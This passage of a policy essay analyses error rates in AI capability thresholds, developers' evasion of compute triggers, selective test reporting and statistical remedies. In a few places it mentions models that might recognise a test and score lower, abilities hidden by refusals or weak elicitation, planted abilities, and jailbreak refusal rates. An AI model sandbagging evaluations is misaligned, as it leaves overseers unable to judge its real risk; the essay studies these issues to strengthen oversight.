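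Under this rule, OpenAI could clear a model if it failed any one of the three tests, but not if it passed them all. GPT-5.2-Codex failed the consistency test, and OpenAI classified it as below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had the capabilities, but treated it as High because it could not rule them out.

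Some scoring rules also favoured caution. A model passed a simulated network attack if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so one with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. In deciding whether models had crossed its thresholds, OpenAI also counted refusals to answer as correct answers, so that a refusal could not hide an ability. This can raise a score substantially, since GPT-5.2-thinking had declined or deflected 30% of the questions on one biology test. The rule prevents misses, but it also gives a model credit for refusing questions it couldn't have answered.

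OpenAI published the scores on the three cyber tests but not the cutoffs, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. The test had 34 problems, each run three times, so the difference is about three of 102 runs. If this test separated the two models, the cutoff was between those scores, and both models could easily have landed on the same side by chance. The gap was wider in the simulated attacks, where the newer model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one passed 8.

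Some evidence also pointed against High capability. The simulated networks had no defenders who might have noticed and disrupted an attack. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any challenge in its test of multi-stage attacks. A developer that presumed the model harmless could have cited this evidence and released it without the extra safeguards.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex more carefully in its blog post about the release than its chief executive, Sam Altman, did on X. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in the post that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and called its approach precautionary. Altman called it OpenAI's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity. Someone who read only his description would reasonably think that OpenAI had found the capability, when the company had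 only failed to rule it out.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on a few days of preliminary tests and on experts' assessments, and the announcement contained no scores, cutoffs or error rates. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

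Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) definitively classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

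These successes are much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because a model is unlikely to break into a protected browser by luck. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems. It described attacks on one browser and one operating system, but didn't say how many systems would be enough and again gave no error rate.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 despite its Critical label, but added stronger protections and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release as a precaution, and it warned users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

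### A threshold that Anthropic judged unmet

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model probably crossed CB-1. It also reports that, under the version of the policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic relies less on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had reached the top of many concrete tests, so the assessment involved more judgement.

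Anthropic has so far concluded that its models fall short of the CB-2 threshold. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it used both automated tests and tests run by people to check whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and noted that it relies heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

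Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new one requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. If developers read the new wording literally, a model that greatly helps a moderately funded team but can't replace the world's best specialists would meet only the old description. The burden of proof therefore depends on the definition as well as the default, because showing that a model can't replace the world's best specialists is much easier than showing that it can't help a competent team.

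An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias threshold decisions towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels that would require less evidence. It also reports that Anthropic deployed protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only CB-1. If so, Anthropic took the precaution without claiming that the model had crossed the other threshold, which seems better than overstating the finding to justify the safeguards.

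### What a precautionary label is worth

The case for precaution is strongest when a miss would be disastrous and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said nobody could be sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* also praises OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a 2% chance of danger justifies acting, so a developer can defend the safeguards without claiming that its model is dangerous.

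The main objection is that a test provides no information if it can never clear a model. If a developer would classify every new model as High whatever the results, the label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and outsiders learn nothing from it. The developer could save the cost of testing and put safeguards on every model.

The objection is right about information, but it isn't an argument against the safeguards. If the possible harm is bad enough, putting safeguards on every model may be the best policy. The objection does show that clearance is the more informative result of a reversed test. In the table above, being caught raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 23%, while being cleared lowers it from 10% to 0.9%. A test that never clears a model can't provide that information. In the invented example, the reversed test clears 64% of harmless models. If the two groups are only one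 standard deviation apart, it clears 26% of them, and if the test can't tell the groups apart at all, it clears 5%, the same share as for dangerous models.

By this standard, the companies' cyber tests were informative. OpenAI's tests placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex later passed all three. OpenAI also ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

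Its biology classification looks less informative. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary label as ChatGPT agent, in almost the same words, and has kept it across the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.3-Codex still scored below the median expert at finding errors in lab procedures, and OpenAI did not name a result that would have removed the label. The practice has also spread. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google, in its safety summary for that model, cannot rule out various thresholds either.

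The label may well be correct, since newer models are generally more capable than the one that first received it. But OpenAI could say what evidence would lead it to remove the label, and that evidence would not be impossibly expensive to collect. Only about 6% of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial completed the core tasks. If language models make no difference, a trial with roughly 200 people in each group, between two and three times as many as in that trial, would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate at the 5% level. A larger trial would not settle the question for trained biologists, and each new model might need another one, but it would make it possible to clear a model.

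Developers could also announce that a model is "treated as High", rather than that it "is High", when they have neither confirmed nor ruled out the capability. The difference matters most if somebody else uses the label to make a more drastic decision. A 23% chance of danger can justify extra monitoring but be too low to justify withdrawing a useful model from everyone, if withdrawing it would do far more harm than monitoring it.

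OpenAI has since shifted part of the burden of proof from a model's capabilities to its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The review assesses whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do, so a developer can pass it without proving that the model is harmless. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its stricter standards.

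Error rates are easier to measure for safeguards than for capabilities, because testers can try to get past a safeguard thousands of times. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's training alone therefore missed 8.5% of those requests, before any outside filtering. This miss rate applies only to the attacks OpenAI thought to include, and an attacker who finds a new method may succeed far more often.

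## How developers' responses change the error rates

Developers can adapt to a trigger. Error rates estimated from models built before the rule existed don't reflect this, because the developers of those models had no reason to avoid it. In the invented example of 100 models, the compute trigger caught 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Suppose that after the law takes effect, developers get three of those eight dangerous models and nine of those 18 harmless ones under the threshold without changing what the models can do. The miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, and the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%. These are the same error rates as with the higher cutoff in the earlier example, even though the threshold in the statute hasn't changed.

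The two groups may not respond equally. If developers of dangerous models expect to lose more from an evaluation, they have a stronger reason to avoid one. If only the three dangerous models moved below the threshold, the miss rate would still rise to 50%, and the false alarm rate would stay at 20%.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Economists have measured this kind of response in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then create a works council, set up a health and safety committee and report detailed information about its staff to the Labour Ministry, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp fall between 49 and 50, whereas the United States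 had no such bulge.

In Garicano and colleagues' model, a firm that would otherwise grow slightly past 50 employees stays at 49 because the extra output isn't worth the extra duties, while a firm that would be much larger accepts them. Without the laws, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increased. The researchers used departures from that pattern to estimate that the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

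This is good evidence that a modest cost can keep many firms below a legal threshold, but it doesn't show how many AI developers would do the same. The French cost grows with each worker, whereas many duties in AI laws probably cost about the same whatever the size of the training run. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would lose little by stopping at 10^25, but one planning to use 10^27 would have to give up 99% of its compute. A French firm that stays at 49 employees really is smaller, but an AI developer that stays under a compute threshold may make up for the lost compute in other ways, so its model could be just as dangerous.

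A bulge would also be much harder to detect in AI. If developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold band of compute, as assumed earlier, about 1.5 a year will fall between 0.8 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. Four in one year might suggest that developers were avoiding the threshold, but chance alone would produce at least four about 6% of the time. Outsiders' estimates of compute can also be wrong by more than the width of that range. McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute it would have used without the law.

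### Gaps in the definition of training compute

SB 53 already blocks some simple ways to stay under its thresholds. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so changing the number format doesn't help. It also combines affiliates' revenues, so a company can't escape the heavier duties by splitting itself up.

Other gaps are harder to close. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that can improve a model without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. The paper predates SB 53, but SB 53's definition can be compared with the same list.

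| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Does the AI Act count it? | Does SB 53 count it? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Usually little effect on general ability | Probably | Yes | Count it only above 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model to train another | Up to about tenfold | Doesn't address the first model's training | Doesn't address the first model's training | Cover the new model if the first is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
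| Adding parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Probably counts both stages | Probably counts both stages | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | No | No | Take this compute into account |

Pistillo and Villalobos would not count all fine-tuning, because it usually adds little compute and is very common. Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that clearly improves a model. In published data, a 2% reduction in loss stood out from chance variation and required 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

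Their rule would exempt ordinary fine-tuning, but it would also give developers another threshold to stay under. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 14% of that amount, the total is 1.03 × 10^26. SB 53 counts all of this compute and covers the model, while the 15% rule would not cover it.

Reusing models is a bigger problem. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from material generated by a large "teacher" model. The AI Act's recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. SB 53 might then require no transparency report for the student.

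Both proposed remedies for reuse have drawbacks. Covering every student of a large teacher would catch many harmless models, such as a small one that only summarises messages on a phone. A tenfold lower threshold suits only students that needed a tenth of the compute, and the savings vary widely. One of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples was only 40% smaller than its teacher, while another took 50 times less compute.

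A training compute threshold can't account for the compute a model uses to answer questions, because whoever runs the model decides how much to use for each answer, often long after training ends. A capability evaluation can deal with this better by giving the model as much compute as an attacker could afford.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use all four techniques, and Pistillo and Villalobos don't show that anyone has used them to avoid a law. The techniques raise the miss rate whatever the developer's motive, so a legislature can justify changing the definition without proving that anyone meant to evade it.

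### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also exceed a threshold and hide it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs divided among many small sites that exchange data over ordinary internet connections. The simulations suggest that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even if each site were too small to require registration under any proposed rule for computing clusters.

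Spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce its legal total, because the AI Act and SB 53 count operations wherever the chips are. To avoid a threshold this way, a developer would have to break the law and conceal it. Rahman estimates that distributed training costs about three times as much as ordinary training at 10^25 FLOP, and that the hardware for 10^26 would cost billions of dollars. A developer would have little reason to spend that much to avoid a few million dollars of testing and paperwork. The risk is more serious for a strict cap or ban, and Rahman took the size limit for each site from a proposed international agreement of that kind.

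The results for the largest runs are also uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from much smaller ones. The largest published run using the main method had about a hundredth of the compute of the runs that Rahman expects to be feasible. In the simulation, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would also produce a model only about as good as an efficient ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the computing power and memory of unregistered clusters. Monitoring internet traffic would probably be too easy to evade.

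### Reporting the best of several tests

With capability tests, a developer can change the error rate without changing the model. On the invented test with a cutoff of 1.645, a dangerous model scores below the cutoff 36% of the time. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the model is caught only if all three scores are above the cutoff. The chance of escape is

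1 − 0.64³ = 74%.

With ten tests, the chance of missing a dangerous model is about 99%. The chance is lower if the tests give similar results, for example because they share questions. A harmless model's chance of a false alarm falls from 5% to about 0.01% with three tests, so a regulator who looked only at false alarms would think the trigger had improved.

Running three tests helps if the developer reports all of them, because the regulator can average the scores to reduce chance variation. A cutoff of 0.95 for the average keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and reduces the miss rate to about 3%. If she sees only the lowest score but knows there were three tests, she can lower the cutoff to 0.34, which also keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and gives a miss rate of 14%. The 74% miss rate arises because she thinks there was only one test.

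Developers can also choose among tests, scoring methods or versions of the model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, but the summary need not include the number of attempts behind a score.

Pre-registration limits these choices. Before testing, the developer records which model it will test, the tasks, the number of runs, the elicitation methods, the scoring rules and when testing will stop. It then reports every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and explains any departure from the plan. Medical journals already expect researchers to register clinical trials in advance.

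Registration is harder to enforce for AI because developers test their models throughout training. A company could try several tests informally and register the one that gave the lowest score. Logging informal runs would help, as would using tasks the developer has never seen, although it matters who holds the tasks and runs the tests.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can report every test and still distort the error rate by choosing when to stop testing. The reversed test, in which a model is presumed dangerous, caps the miss rate at 5%. But if the developer runs up to ten tests, checks the average after each one and stops as soon as the model passes, the miss rate rises to about 17%. With no limit on the number of tests, a typical dangerous model would eventually pass.

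One solution is to fix the number of tests in advance. Another is to use e-values, which let the developer stop testing whenever it likes. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

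A likelihood ratio is an e-value. In the invented test, a score of x is e^(2 − 2x) times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and this ratio averages exactly 1 among dangerous models. The tester multiplies the ratios from successive independent tests, and the running product measures the evidence that the model is harmless. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) calls a series an e-process if it is still an e-value whenever somebody decides to stop. Ville's inequality limits the chance that an e-process ever reaches a given level. If the model is dangerous, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

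A regulator could therefore clear a model only when the total reaches 20. A dangerous model would then have at most a 5% chance of passing, however many tests the developer ran. If the regulator instead presumed the model harmless and looked for evidence of danger, she could use the inverse ratio, and a harmless model would have at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

This protection makes a single test less likely to clear a harmless model. After one test, the e-value reaches 20 for only 31% of harmless models, whereas the ordinary reversed test clears 64%. After two tests, the e-value rule has cleared about 66%.

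E-values don't protect against selective reporting. If a developer runs three separate series and reports only the best, a dangerous model's chance of passing can be as high as 14%. E-values also depend on knowing how dangerous models score. If weak elicitation lowers those scores by half a point, the limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to 22%.

### Making a bluff unprofitable

The rules for testing can also affect who applies to be tested. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that ordinary hypothesis tests don't discourage applicants who know their product is bad. With a 5% error rate, somebody with a worthless drug may still profit from paying for a trial in the hope that the drug passes by chance.

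Suppose that a trial costs c, approval is worth b to the applicant, and a bad product passes with probability α. The applicant's average profit from applying is αb − c. An applicant who knows the product is bad therefore gains nothing on average if

**α ≤ c/b.**

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company loses $5 million on average by running a trial of an ineffective drug. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. In the second case, if there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. Reducing an ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable even when approval is worth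 $1 billion.

The limit varies greatly between products. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculates that it is about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval. But for a drug that would earn $10 billion after a $50 million trial, the limit is 0.5%.

This approach doesn't require a base rate or an estimate of how much harm a bad product would do, because the regulator never approves a bad product if everyone who has one stays away. An earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), shows that this approach gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome. It is also close to the best policy for a regulator who thinks nearly all potential applicants have bad products. Tetenov offers this as a reason for the common practice of capping one error rate before considering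 the other.

Bates and colleagues extend the idea to approvals of different sizes, where the regulator limits how much an applicant may earn according to the strength of its evidence. Bluffing is unprofitable if the permitted earnings, divided by the cost of the trial, are an e-value. Chugg and colleagues show how to do this when the applicant chooses when to stop the trial. For an AI model that costs $2 million to test, a regulator could allow a limited release worth $20 million when the e-value reaches 20, and a wider one worth another $100 million when it reaches 100. A developer that knows its model is dangerous has at most a 1 in 20 chance of the first and a 1 in 100 chance of the second, so it can expect to earn no more than the $2 million it spent on testing. The regulator can't take these rewards back if later evidence is worse, just as it can't recall a model whose weights are public.

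### Does the condition fit AI developers?

For an AI test that decides whether to clear a model, α is the miss rate. If testing costs $2 million and clearance is worth $100 million, the miss rate must be at most 2% to deter bluffing. The invented test meets this limit with a cutoff of −0.05, which flags 52% of harmless models. If clearance is worth $1 billion, the limit is 0.2%, and the test flags 81% of harmless models. Clearance of a leading model could easily be worth that much, so existing tests may not be accurate enough to deter bluffing without flagging most harmless models.

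A developer's incentive to repeat a test also depends on what each repeat costs. If every attempt costs $2 million and the miss rate is below 2%, the developer loses money on average however many times it tries. If the $2 million pays for setting up the test and further runs are almost free, a developer that reports the best of three runs at a 2% miss rate has a 5.9% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared, and gains $3.9 million on average. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus similarly conclude that a Bonferroni correction is appropriate when research costs the same however many hypotheses are tested, and that no correction is needed when costs rise in proportion to their number. Automated AI tests seem closer to the fixed-cost case.

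More basically, the simple condition assumes that applicants know whether their product is bad, but AI developers often run tests because they don't know what a model can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. With a 2% miss rate and a 52% false alarm rate, the model has about a 43% chance of passing, so the developer expects to gain by applying. The rule deters developers that know their model is dangerous, but it doesn't deter this one, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies applicants who have only a prior probability that their product is good. It derives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistaken, and shows that no tighter guarantee is possible without further assumptions about applicants' behaviour and beliefs.

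The theory also assumes that a bad product stays off the market if nobody applies for approval. That is true of drugs, but none of the compute laws requires approval before release. A developer that stays under a compute threshold avoids the extra duties and can still sell its model. Stricter testing deters bad applicants in medicine, but in AI, stricter testing above the threshold would give developers more reason to stay below it, which could increase misses.

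The condition fits the AI Act's rebuttal process better, because a provider above 10^25 FLOP keeps its duties unless it applies for an exemption and succeeds. Suppose preparing the case costs $500,000 and success would save $2 million. A 25% chance of wrongly exempting a capable model would be low enough to deter a provider that knows its model is capable from applying. But it would be far too high if many providers were honestly mistaken about their models and each wrong exemption caused an average of $100 million in harm. The condition is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the miss rate than as a way to choose it, because the choice also depends on the harm caused by honest mistakes.

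## Whether and how a law could set error rates

A law could require that any test a developer uses to clear a model miss at most 5% of dangerous models. None of the AI laws described so far has such a rule, although every cutoff in them implies a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

Stating an error rate in the law would make legislators debate a tradeoff that a cutoff alone hides. Few legislators could say what tradeoff a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP involves. But they could debate whether it is fair to put 36% of harmless models through extra scrutiny so that no more than 5% of dangerous ones are missed, which is the tradeoff on the invented test.

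A stated error rate would also make evaluators' results comparable, which a shared pass mark does not. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two image detectors on the same photographs, with both set to raise an alarm at a score of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. Two laboratories that apply the same pass mark to different AI tests could have error rates that differ as much without knowing it.

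The third advantage is that officials could later check the rule against its record. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. Acting early is less risky if the law defines in advance what would count as failure.

### Too few dangerous models to check

But nobody could show that a test met the 5% limit. By the formula for clean test results, a test would have to catch all of 59 independent dangerous models to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 5%. If it missed one, it would need 93 models. Even a 20% limit would require 14, with none missed.

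Kumar and Manning counted only about 30 models of any kind above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. If three of them were dangerous and a test caught all three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Several versions of one company's model would not count as independent cases. Even a good test would be hard to validate, because one that misses 2% of dangerous models has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 in a sample of 59.

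By the time a regulator had found 59 dangerous models, the earliest would be obsolete and developers would have adapted to the test. The error rate would also depend on which models were counted, so the law would have to specify them.

False alarms are easier to check than misses, because everybody accepts that many models are harmless. If a law set limits on both errors, officials could enforce only the limit on false alarms, and evaluators would have a reason to reduce false alarms even if misses increased. The public might also assume that somebody had measured the 5% in the statute.

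These objections are strong against a miss rate for all dangerous models, but much weaker against an error rate for a particular test. A law could require, for example, that a laboratory trial have at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that doubles novices' success rate. The design and size of the trial determine that chance, so checking it requires volunteers rather than a collection of dangerous models. The limit would cover only random errors, not errors from weak elicitation, and it would not show that doubling novices' success is the right definition of danger.

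### Drugs, speeding tickets and satellites

Other fields have long set error rates, under conditions that AI only partly shares. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the best rates for American drug approval, where the usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. It based the harm of rejecting a good drug on how much death and disability the disease causes, and the harm of approving a useless one on its side effects. The best rate was roughly 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and slightly over 1% for prostate cancer.

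Legislators regulating AI could also set a separate error rate for each harm. If missing a model that helps with biological weapons is ten times as bad as missing one that helps with hacking, and everything else is equal, the biology cutoff should be 1.15 lower on the invented scale. But legislators have no equivalent of the disease statistics, because no AI disaster of the relevant size has happened. Drug trials also assign patients to treatments at random, which makes it possible to set the chance of a false approval without testing drugs known to be useless. Among AI tests, only trials that randomise people, such as Hong and colleagues', have this advantage.

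When a quantity near a legal limit cannot be measured exactly, the international measurement guide JCGM 106 (2012) recommends a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the value at which the inspector acts. In one of its examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar's standard uncertainty is 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. A safety regulator would put the margin below the limit. If developers' compute counts have a standard uncertainty of 10%, a regulator who wants to be about 98% sure of catching a model at 10^25 FLOP should act on reported totals above 8.3 × 10^24.

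Guard bands, such as the 42% cutoff in the earlier example of a 100-question test, would work for compute counts and for chance variation in test scores. They can't correct a limit that is in the wrong place, because metrologists take the limit as given. The guide also distinguishes the risk of error for the item just measured from the average risk over all items. A developer with one model caught by a threshold needs that distinction.

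Collision warning for satellites has more in common with AI safety. Collisions are rare but disastrous, precautions are minor by comparison, and poor data can make a dangerous case look safe. According to Carpenter and colleagues, operators often plan avoidance manoeuvres while the tracking is still uncertain, and the vast majority turn out to be false alarms. The calculated probability can also make a safe case look dangerous. When NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot manoeuvre, approached a dead Russian satellite, the probability of a collision kept rising until the closest approach, but they did not collide.

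Operators can calculate a miss rate without waiting for collisions, by simulating them with a physical model of how tracking errors arise. They also build up a record quickly, because each real approach is over within days. AI testers have no comparable model of how tests miss dangerous abilities, and an AI model that has done no harm after a year may still be dangerous.

### Setting a cutoff from labelled cases

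A regulator who had some models known to be dangerous could calculate a cutoff from those models' scores. Conformal methods do this without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution, such as the normal.

Suppose a regulator has scores for 19 models known to be dangerous and sets the cutoff at the lowest score. If a twentieth dangerous model is like the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the rest and being missed. In general, with n such models and a target miss rate of α, the cutoff is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 18 models and a 5% target, k is zero and the rule has to flag every model.

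The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 models she might have had. In about one in seven of those sets, none of the 19 scores is very low, so the cutoff misses more than 10% of dangerous models. If she wants 95% confidence that her own cutoff misses at most 5%, she needs 59 models again.

Sandireddy applied the method to the fire detectors. He split 4,306 labelled images in half 200 times, each time setting the cutoff on one half and checking it on the other. With a target miss rate of 5%, both detectors missed just under 5% on average, with false alarm rates of 1.2% to 3.0%. With a 1% target, the false alarm rates rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some of the missed images had scored zero because the detector found nothing in them, and no useful cutoff can catch those. An AI test has the same problem when testers fail to bring out an ability that the model has.

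The detectors met the overall 5% target even though they caught only about 91% to 92% of images that showed smoke without fire, because they did better on the rest. An AI law that set only an overall target could have the same problem. If a test misses 1% of 80 models that are dangerous for hacking and 21% of 20 that are dangerous for biology, its overall miss rate is 5%. A separate limit for each harm would prevent this, but each limit would need its own set of labelled models.

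The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally probable. Shuffled photographs meet this condition, but AI models do not, because later ones differ from earlier ones. More capable models may score higher, which would reduce misses, or they may recognise the test and score lower. Models with a planted ability aren't exchangeable with ordinary ones either. For now, the method seems more useful for safeguards with plenty of labelled examples, such as OpenAI's filter for biology conversations.

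### Requiring both triggers or either one

A law can also change its error rates by combining triggers. Suppose a compute filter flags 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, an evaluation flags 80% and 10%, and their errors are independent. If the law restricts only models that both triggers flag, it restricts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of harmless ones. If either trigger is enough, the law misses only the models that both triggers miss, so it restricts 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of dangerous models and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% of harmless ones.

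Independence is unlikely here, because the evaluation may also miss dangerous models more often when they were trained with little compute, and large harmless models may score higher than small ones. The next table shows the effect of such overlap. The expected loss is per model, for a 10% base rate, with a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 50.

| Overlap between the triggers | Both required: dangerous and harmless caught | Expected loss | Either enough: dangerous and harmless caught | Expected loss |
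|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 64%, 3% | 1.83 | 96%, 37% | 0.53 |
| Halfway | 72%, 6.5% | 1.46 | 88%, 33.5% | 0.90 |
| As large as possible | 80%, 10% | 1.09 | 80%, 30% | 1.27 |

Overlap makes the "both" rule catch more models and the "either" rule catch fewer. With no overlap, the "either" rule is clearly the best policy. With half overlap, its loss is no lower than the 0.90 from regulating every model, and with full overlap its loss is higher.

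Some limits hold however much the two triggers' misses overlap. A rule that requires both triggers can't miss more than the sum of their separate miss rates, here 40%. A rule that accepts either can't miss more than the better trigger alone, here 20%. A legislature that wanted to limit misses to 5% in a two-stage process could therefore allow each stage 2.5%, without knowing how their errors are related.

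The two rules also need different amounts of testing. Under the "both" rule, evaluators test only the 35 models in every 100 that the filter catches. Under the "either" rule, they test the other 65 instead, most of which come from developers that today's laws don't require to test anything.

### Rebutting and updating a threshold

The AI Act's presumption makes a compute filter work somewhat like the "both" rule. Under Article 52, a provider above 10^25 FLOP can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission exempted every model that the evaluation above would clear, the law would cover 64% of dangerous models instead of 80%. If it accepted only evaluations that miss at most 5% of dangerous models, coverage would be 76%. "Sufficiently substantiated" could mean either standard, and providers would know what to aim for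 if guidance gave a number.

Updating a threshold matters as much as rebuttal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a compute threshold needs a way to change it, and cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth in two years.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Possible direction |
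|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Up or down |

In Europe, the Commission changes the threshold by a delegated act, which the AI Act lets it adopt without new legislation. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. The last bill in the table, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make federal testing a condition of release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any new definition of the covered systems would need a joint resolution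 of Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to naming both errors. It requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and "do not encompass those whose activities do not". No compute threshold can do both perfectly, and the bill doesn't specify which error to prefer. It also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. That power can reduce false alarms but not misses, which would increase if dangerous abilities took less compute to train.

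### Duties that attach to the company

A law can avoid some of the difficulty of classifying models by regulating companies instead. A developer then gains less by keeping one model under the compute threshold, because its other models and its spending still bring it under the law.

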